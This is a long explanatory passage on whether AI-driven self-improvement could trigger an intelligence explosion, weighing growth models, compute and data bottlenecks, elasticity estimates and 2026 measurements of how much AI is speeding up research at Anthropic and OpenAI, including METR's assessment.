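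Ord's more important objection concerns generation time, the time from one AI system to its improved successor. The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a better system before it can use it. Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and that each three-month generation adds the square of its current value. Over a year, *A* rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If the feedback were continuous, *A* would become infinite after three months, when the version with separate generations has reached 2.

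With generations of fixed length, growth can be very fast but can't reach infinity by any date, because only a finite number of generations fit into the time available. An asymptote requires infinitely many, so each has to be shorter than the last, and they have to shrink quickly enough that their total length stays finite. If generations took 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months and kept halving, infinitely many would fit into one year. If they took 6, 3, 2 and 1.5 months instead (6 months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their total length would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

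Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and would soon stop helping. Better pre-training takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth in an explosion would be faster than exponential while generation times fell towards a minimum, then continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off as the software ran out of room to improve.

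Ord's argument is a good objection to extending the growth model to its asymptote, which hardly anyone does. It is weaker against forecasts like Forethought's, which already include a ceiling on software and cover only the period when the model might still be accurate. Ord also warns that his argument doesn't mean self-improvement is safe. If AI made research ten times faster, without any further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

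Ord's analysis also implies that an explosion would be harder to detect. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, it would be faster than exponential, but this wouldn't show that an asymptote was coming. Measurements over a limited period can't settle whether one is coming, because growth may later slow down or accelerate. Time horizons are a particularly poor guide. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be unable to learn a new skill from a few examples. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

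*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about delay using a different model. Its version of the threshold depends on a number that compares how strongly an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. When it is below 1, they fade, as an epidemic does when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

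If this number were 1.5 and a cycle took three months, the effects of an improvement could grow at most about fivefold in a year, because a year has four cycles and 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5. Hiring more human researchers or running more AI researchers would not raise that limit. Cutting the cycle to six weeks would raise it to about 26-fold.

Burtsev also shows that rapid progress does not prove self-amplification. One company could be improving its AI quickly just because it spends a lot, while another could have crossed the threshold but still be speeding up too slowly for anyone to notice. Companies can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. If each of two companies has a value of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, the combined value is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Improvements could spread between them through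 published research, shared software and staff who change employers.

### How retraining slows the loop

Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to shorter generations. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month run would have to finish in about nine days to keep up. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training and more efficient training methods could get around this.

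Forethought estimates how much the need to retrain AI systems would slow the acceleration. In a typical accelerating run of its model, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. To allow for retraining, Forethought adds a sixth doubling, which the AI company uses entirely to halve the length of its training run. Progress then accelerates somewhat more slowly, but the chance of at least three years' progress in one year is essentially unchanged, at 57% with the adjustment and 56% without it.

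The adjustment assumes that a company can always trade better software for shorter training runs. That seems reasonable for cutting a run from three months to a few weeks, but much less certain for cutting it to a few hours, because staff or AI systems must also prepare the data, test the new model and fix any problems. Retraining is therefore unlikely to prevent AI research from making a few years of progress in one, but it could well prevent the much faster bursts that the growth model allows.

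### The threshold before full automation

AI research could start to accelerate itself while people still do part of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take for AI to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This could happen without full automation if each new model adds enough to the research that people and AI do together. Full automation wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the AI improved.

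The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

1. The returns to research effort.
2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency increases.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They set the returns to research effort at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third quantity at about 6.5 from the historical link between training compute and index scores. The second must therefore be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching between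 them would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, and the company's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

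The threshold is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training, and the paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all of AI software. If the tenfold estimate were right and research effort still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which a 9% gain would exceed. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

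The calculation therefore gives only weak evidence that the threshold is still ahead. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's nine authors, calls the figures "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration is still possible. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They have released almost no data on how much they spend running AI researchers.

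Even if AI research crossed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, because the other step still needs its half of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the other step. They expect the biggest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

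The acceleration could also be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to favour software, mathematics and other easily checked tasks. That would widen the gap between digital and physical work, though the gap could close again if the narrow system discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

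## Whether computing power and data hold software progress back

Even software progress depends on chips, both to run automated researchers and to test their ideas, because researchers test most ideas by training an AI model and measuring how well it does. The simplest growth model leaves this out and treats research labour as the only input. If a fixed stock of chips tightly limits research, a software explosion is unlikely to go far and could do little to shorten the lag in robotics.

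AI companies already use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to those final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, AI-generated training data and unreleased models. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

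AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) also identified compute for experiments as a likely bottleneck, even with 900 times as much research labour.

No leading company is keeping its stock of chips fixed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But a software explosion might take months, while new chip factories take years, so treating the stock as fixed over those months is a reasonable approximation.

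### How a scarce input limits output

Economists often combine two inputs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. In words, research output is a kind of average of compute and labour, and the lower the elasticity σ, the more the scarcer input drags the average down. In symbols:

Y = [a · K^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

*Y* is research output, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the relative importance of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^a · L^(1−a).

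Suppose that compute and labour matter equally, so *a* is 0.5, and that both start at 1. Now suppose research labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

| σ | Output after a hundredfold rise in labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

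When σ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers only double output, and adding more raises it almost no further. When σ is 1 or more, adding researchers always raises output, though by much less than in proportion.

A ceiling on output would also end any acceleration, because research effort could no longer grow while ideas kept getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that the conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs matter equally, *r* must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

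### What companies bought as chips got cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from how AI companies spent their money. They used 27 observations, each covering one company (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek) in one year between 2014 and 2024. A company trying to keep costs down will use more of whichever input gets cheaper, and it will switch further if the inputs are good substitutes. If chips halved in price relative to wages, a σ of 0.5 would imply 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and a σ of 2.58 would imply six times as much.

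Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose steeply. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If σ is that high, a large supply of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

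The two estimates conflict because the first uses the price of compute, which fell, and the second uses the price of a large experiment, which rose. If chips become ten times cheaper but the largest model needs 100 times as much computation, an experiment on that scale costs ten times as much. When a company spends a growing share of its budget on chips, the first analysis implies that it is switching to compute because compute has become cheaper, while the second implies that it is paying more and more for something it can't do without.

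The first estimate is open to doubt for a good statistical reason. Adjusting for the size of training runs changed σ enormously, but it should not have changed σ at all if raw compute were the right input. The second estimate, however, depends on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had a single report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and from it they assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, although they were trying to measure its effect.

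Denain and Wu's figures suggest a very different ratio. If research compute means everything except the final training runs, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on it as on those runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but no public data show whether it did. Neither value of σ is reliable enough to use in a forecast, but the contrast between them suggests that whether compute holds software progress back depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

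### Whether small experiments are enough

If small experiments are enough, better software alone can relieve the shortage of compute. A company that halves the computation needed to train a given model can run twice as many experiments on equally capable models and twice as many AI researchers. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is, so each improvement raises the ceiling on output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives this as one of its main replies to the compute objection. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* adds that the formula describes output at a single moment and leaves out how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive later.

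The reply fails if experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, because better software doesn't let a company run more experiments of that size.

Forethought has two answers to this. First, researchers might learn to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of their company's compute. Second, over the past ten years the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer large experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. The second answer is weaker than it looks because progress comes mostly from a few leading companies, each of which could have maintained its own number of large experiments by buying a growing share of the world's chips.

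Extrapolating from small experiments is also risky. A 2026 review of software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Other changes help only once models are bigger. Training a model to reason step by step, for example, would plausibly have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but later became one of the most important advances.

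Forethought also objects to using estimates of σ from the rest of the economy. Sceptics had cited an estimate of about 0.7 for American factories, which would cap AI progress at roughly six times its present speed. In such studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses reorganise around whatever is plentiful. AIs doing research might reorganise in days or weeks, and could also concentrate on the kinds of research that need the least compute.

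These are good reasons to distrust the factory figure, but they don't supply a better one. Forethought prefers a σ between about 0.83 and 1, largely because it judges a ceiling below 30 times today's speed to be implausibly low. It says the exact value within this range matters little early in an explosion, when research labour has grown between tenfold and 1,000-fold. By the formula, though, a 1,000-fold rise in labour multiplies output by 10 if σ is 0.83, which means a decade of progress in a year, and by 32 if σ is 1, which means a decade in less than four months.

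AI companies' continued demand for chips is evidence against a very low σ for raw compute. If σ were very low, the formula implies that a company that kept adding chips much faster than staff should end up with more chips than its staff could use. AI companies have been doing roughly that for years, and they still want more. But this isn't evidence against a low σ for large experiments, since those have never become plentiful.

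Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance that, despite the limits on compute, software will become at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year on the same hardware.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Even if automated researchers can find plenty of ideas with a fixed supply of chips, those ideas may help less than past experience suggests. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated the source of these gains by removing individual improvements from a small model and retraining it. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the ones tested made a small model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the standard type of network for language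 before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

The results were very different when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept widening as compute increased, and it reaches 352-fold if the trend continues to 2023 compute levels. Balancing model size and training data better contributes another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, or nearly 12 doublings, and just over 10 of those come from the two changes that depend on scale.

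Much of what looked like steady discovery may therefore have been growth in compute, which let companies get more out of two old ideas. Gundlach and colleagues show that the usual measure of progress can mislead. A series of ever larger modern transformers seems to become about 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no improvement when compared with a plain transformer. If computing power were fixed, the models would stop growing and this apparent progress would stop too.

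This matters for *r* because most estimates of it attribute the whole gain in efficiency to research effort. Forethought accepts that software progress might be half as fast without growth in training compute. That would halve *r*, which Forethought says could very plausibly block an explosion. But its median estimate of 1.2 already includes a cut of nearly that size for ideas that need more hardware, so halving it again would be a mistake.

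Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is tiny by today's standards. According to Epoch AI's review, their conclusion extends the trend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training and everything since 2023, and relied on others' estimates of the effect of better data. The review notes that AI had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

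It also takes far less compute to invent an idea than to get the full benefit from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight modern chips. A quarter needed hardly any compute. Even the transformer came from experiments on a single machine. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that researchers could keep improving models even if the world's total compute stopped growing.

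But Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers on ideas that worked. Failed attempts and later large-scale tests would raise the total, possibly by a lot. The computation used to develop each new improvement was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the ideas from 2017 that took little computation may not be typical of those still to be found.

With a fixed supply of chips, automated researchers could probably keep finding small improvements, but they would lose the gains that came from making models bigger. They might also discover a design as important as the transformer. Leading companies already have enough compute to benefit from such a design, so software efficiency could jump many-fold at once. Progress would be less steady than in the growth model, and its pace would depend on how common these designs are. Epoch AI's reviewer suspects they are rare, since people would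 otherwise have found more of them.

The same review estimates that software efficiency grows tenfold a year (80% interval 2 to 50), up from the older estimate of threefold. That change alone would raise many estimates of *r* several-fold. The reviewer still thinks an explosion is less likely than before, because of the dependence on scale, and gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year. This is within Forethought's range of 10 to 40%, though the two disagree much more about the arguments.

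### Better data from a limited supply

Better data may have contributed more to past progress than better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of published designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

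Most of these datasets are selections from the same collection of web pages, and careful filtering can improve a fixed collection only so far. Filtering may also matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. But automated researchers could be good at choosing data. They could train small models on different selections and keep the selection that gave the best results.

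Companies also pay experts to write demonstrations and build practice problems. Forethought expects this to become less useful once AI is better than the experts, because nobody could then supply better examples than the AI's own. AI would then have to make its own training data.

Models can generate their own training data where software can check the results. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so a model can practise on problems that no person could solve. A model can also run for a long time to produce a good example, and its successor can learn from that example to produce equally good work faster. But both approaches use a lot of chip time, so a company that eased its data shortage this way could worsen its compute shortage.

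Neither approach helps much with judgments that take months to test, such as which idea to pick for the next big training run. The company never sees how the ideas it rejected would have performed, and it makes only a handful of such decisions a year, so it has very little to learn from.

If AI still needs many more examples than a person to learn something, it might be bad at using its own inventions. Today's models can work with the transformer because they have trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. Almost no such material would exist for a replacement that AI had just invented. AI could write the missing tutorials, but models often learn less from purely AI-written text than from a mixture that includes human writing.

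Forethought argues that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they would hold back every new generation of AI about equally. Suppose three successive steps would otherwise take 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months. If poor data made each step 50% longer, they would take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, but each would still be shorter than the one before.

The argument depends on the handicap staying the same at each step. If it were negligible in the first step but made the second 33% longer and the third about 75% longer, each would take six months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. That may be right, but nobody has experience training AI in fields where it is far beyond every human expert.

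### Tasks that stay with people

Data could also delay the point at which AI takes over the research. Forethought thinks that if training AI on one research task helps little with others, AI companies may have to gather examples of most parts of a large and varied job. They are unusually well placed to do this because the work happens in their own offices and on their own computers. Until they succeed, people will still have to do some of the tasks, which can slow the rest of the research.

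*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which AI can do. The parameter σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Suppose σ is zero, meaning extra work elsewhere doesn't help at all, and AI takes over 90% of the tasks. The human staff can then put ten times as much effort into the remaining 10%, so total research effort can rise at most tenfold, however many AI researchers the company runs. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold.

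Progress keeps accelerating in this model only if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough and the same chips do more and more of the automated work. Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for the first (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the second (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, partly because the data are historical rather than from current research. The second return was the lower one in 80% of simulations, so a shortage of AI labour looks like a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do.

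That ranking relies heavily on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. But some of the hardest tasks to automate may be short. After years of practice, a researcher might need only a minute to see that an idea won't work. The spread of task lengths comes from 96 tasks in METR's tests, which may not resemble a researcher's working week. The model also leaves out limits on the compute available for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower the 49%.

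A company with millions of AI researchers would also need to coordinate them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that coordination has rarely been the main obstacle to research, because the number of researchers has grown slowly enough for methods of coordination to keep up. It could become the main obstacle if automation increased that number very suddenly.

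### Evidence that would settle it

The most informative experiment would randomly assign very different amounts of compute to similar research teams, then test their best ideas in a large model. Epoch AI's review suggests a similar test of how software progress changes when researchers are short of compute. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many ideas that worked at large scale, a fixed supply of chips would limit software progress only weakly. If most of their ideas failed at that scale, the argument that compute holds progress back would be much stronger. Some teams should also get far more AI help than others, since the dispute is about what happens when labour becomes abundant. Repeating Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons on much larger models would test how far past gains depended on scale.

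AI companies could answer much of the question from their own records. They know how big each experiment was, which ideas they adopted, and how often a promising result in a small model held up in the final one. Several years of these records, including the failures, would show whether useful experiments have had to grow with the models. Annual figures on how companies divide their chips among experiments, final training runs and AI researchers would replace the fixed one-third that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

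The most useful figure to measure for Tadepalli's model is how quickly the compute needed to run AI at a given level of performance is falling. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the simulations, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. At least one company, Anthropic, already has better evidence on tasks that resist automation. It has sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals.

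## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much their research relies on AI, and METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much difference AI makes. The simplest figures, such as the share of code that AI writes, measure activity, which can increase greatly without much more progress. How fast a company's models improve is much better evidence, but the data are noisy, and improvement can speed up for reasons other than AI's contribution.

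### Code and delegated work

Tom's Hardware reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own software. This is weak evidence about speed, because engineers may spend the time they save on writing code correcting what Claude wrote.

The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code than people, and engineers may also build things that weren't worth the effort when code took longer to write.

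Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. Kwa (2026) assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and uses standard economic models of how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. In all of them, coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if coding accounts for 40% of the value of research and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code raises output 2.3-fold. But others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the result depends on the assumption about quality. If half of the new code were useless, the gain in this example would fall to 1.7-fold.

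Anthropic's September figures on delegation come closer to measuring research itself. In March, Claude did 1% of the work with only high-level supervision, and by August it did 26%. If that 26% used to take 26% of the staff's time and now takes none, the same people could do about 1.35 times as much work. The gain would be larger if Claude also helped with the rest of the work, but smaller if supervising and correcting it took much time. This is why Narayanan could accept the figures and still doubt that research had become much faster.

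In its September report, OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These figures show how heavily researchers rely on agents, but they don't measure what the agents accomplish, because an agent that spends all night on a mistake adds as much running time as one that spends the night finding a better training method.

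Agents at OpenAI also depend on people for direction. OpenAI found that their output grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Agents became more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

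This activity appears to be removing real obstacles. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, and attendance has fallen so far that one team has stopped. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had many more chips than in 2025, so the increase isn't due to the agents alone. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

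### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial, METR (2025) found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, but better tools have made the trial harder to repeat. In a follow-up study, METR (2026) had trouble getting a fair sample of tasks because programmers didn't want to risk doing some of them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. When programmers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimates its benefit.

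In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value and speed of their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times for value and 3 times for speed. METR expects speed to overstate value. For example, making a chart in ten minutes instead of half an hour is three times as fast, but it adds little value if nobody needed the chart. Looking back, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to think the answers were too high.

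Anthropic's staff have given much higher estimates. Earlier in 2026, its engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean AI was as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings, which it considers very unlikely. By October, staff put their speed-up from the company's most capable internal model at about 12 times on average, but they gave these estimates in informal polls, using emoji reactions to messages. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

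Even an accurate estimate of how fast individual researchers work would not show how fast the company's models improve. If a researcher needs a day to set up an experiment that then runs for three days, cutting the setup to an hour makes the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast. The researcher could prepare several experiments at once, but they would all need chips, and some would test ideas that weren't good enough to try before.

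### Tests of research ability

Tests avoid the problem of self-assessment, and scores have risen quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A test program can leave far more room for improvement than code that experts have spent years tuning, so this result has not made training at Anthropic 52 times cheaper.

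Anthropic concluded in the same essay that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that it is still much worse at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

METR's November capability update found a similar split in publicly available models. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, but the models did poorly on tasks that require judgment. They failed to design useful tests of AI systems and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short.

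The update also shows why research ability is getting harder to measure. As models improve, METR needs longer tasks, and timing a person on a month-long task means paying someone skilled for a month. METR has therefore had to estimate how long people would take on some of the longest tasks. Software also can't reliably score tasks that depend on judgment, and experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer.

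Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but that difficulty rises fairly steadily beyond that. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the doubling time had stayed the same throughout, underlying ability would have been growing faster in the later period.

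Companies' private tests are also becoming less able to measure progress. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests no longer captured all of its models' gains, Benzinga (2026) reports. Measuring progress is even harder for outside testers because the strongest models are often unreleased, and a company may use one in its research for months before anyone else can test it.

A high score shows that a model could contribute to research, but not that it has made research faster. A company might be short of chips for the experiments a model proposes, or its staff might not trust the model enough to let it work alone. Finding out whether research has sped up requires looking at how quickly successive models improve.

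### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assessed this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

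Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. It puts AI models on a common scale even if they took different tests. A statistician can do the same for students who sat different exams by working out how hard each exam was, as long as enough students sat more than one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes a version covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to Anthropic. To look for an acceleration, an analyst fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier one's.

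METR's main analysis gave a ratio of 1.9 for the period after October 2025. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the two years before.

| Estimate of the new pace | Multiple of the old pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
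| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Much of the wider range comes from different assumptions about the tests' relative difficulty. An index of ability has no natural unit like a metre, so analysts can disagree about whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as big as a rise from 140 to 150. METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

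METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look bigger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, in which case the figure based on Anthropic's models alone could be the better guide.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. The 80% is a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try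 far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. But METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

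Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive. Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making its models more capable.

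The redactions make the report less trustworthy than a fully public one, but it should not be ignored. METR kept control of its conclusions and was willing to criticise Anthropic, even though it recognised that it might lose future access by doing so. In August, Anthropic said publicly that its research was not yet going twice as fast, but in the private version of the same report it called a doubling plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

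### Whether Anthropic was only catching up

One sceptical explanation is that Anthropic benefited late from a change that had already sped up OpenAI. It comes from a later reply to METR's assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that began in 2024. On the public version of the index, the best models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. The pace of improvement in Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025.

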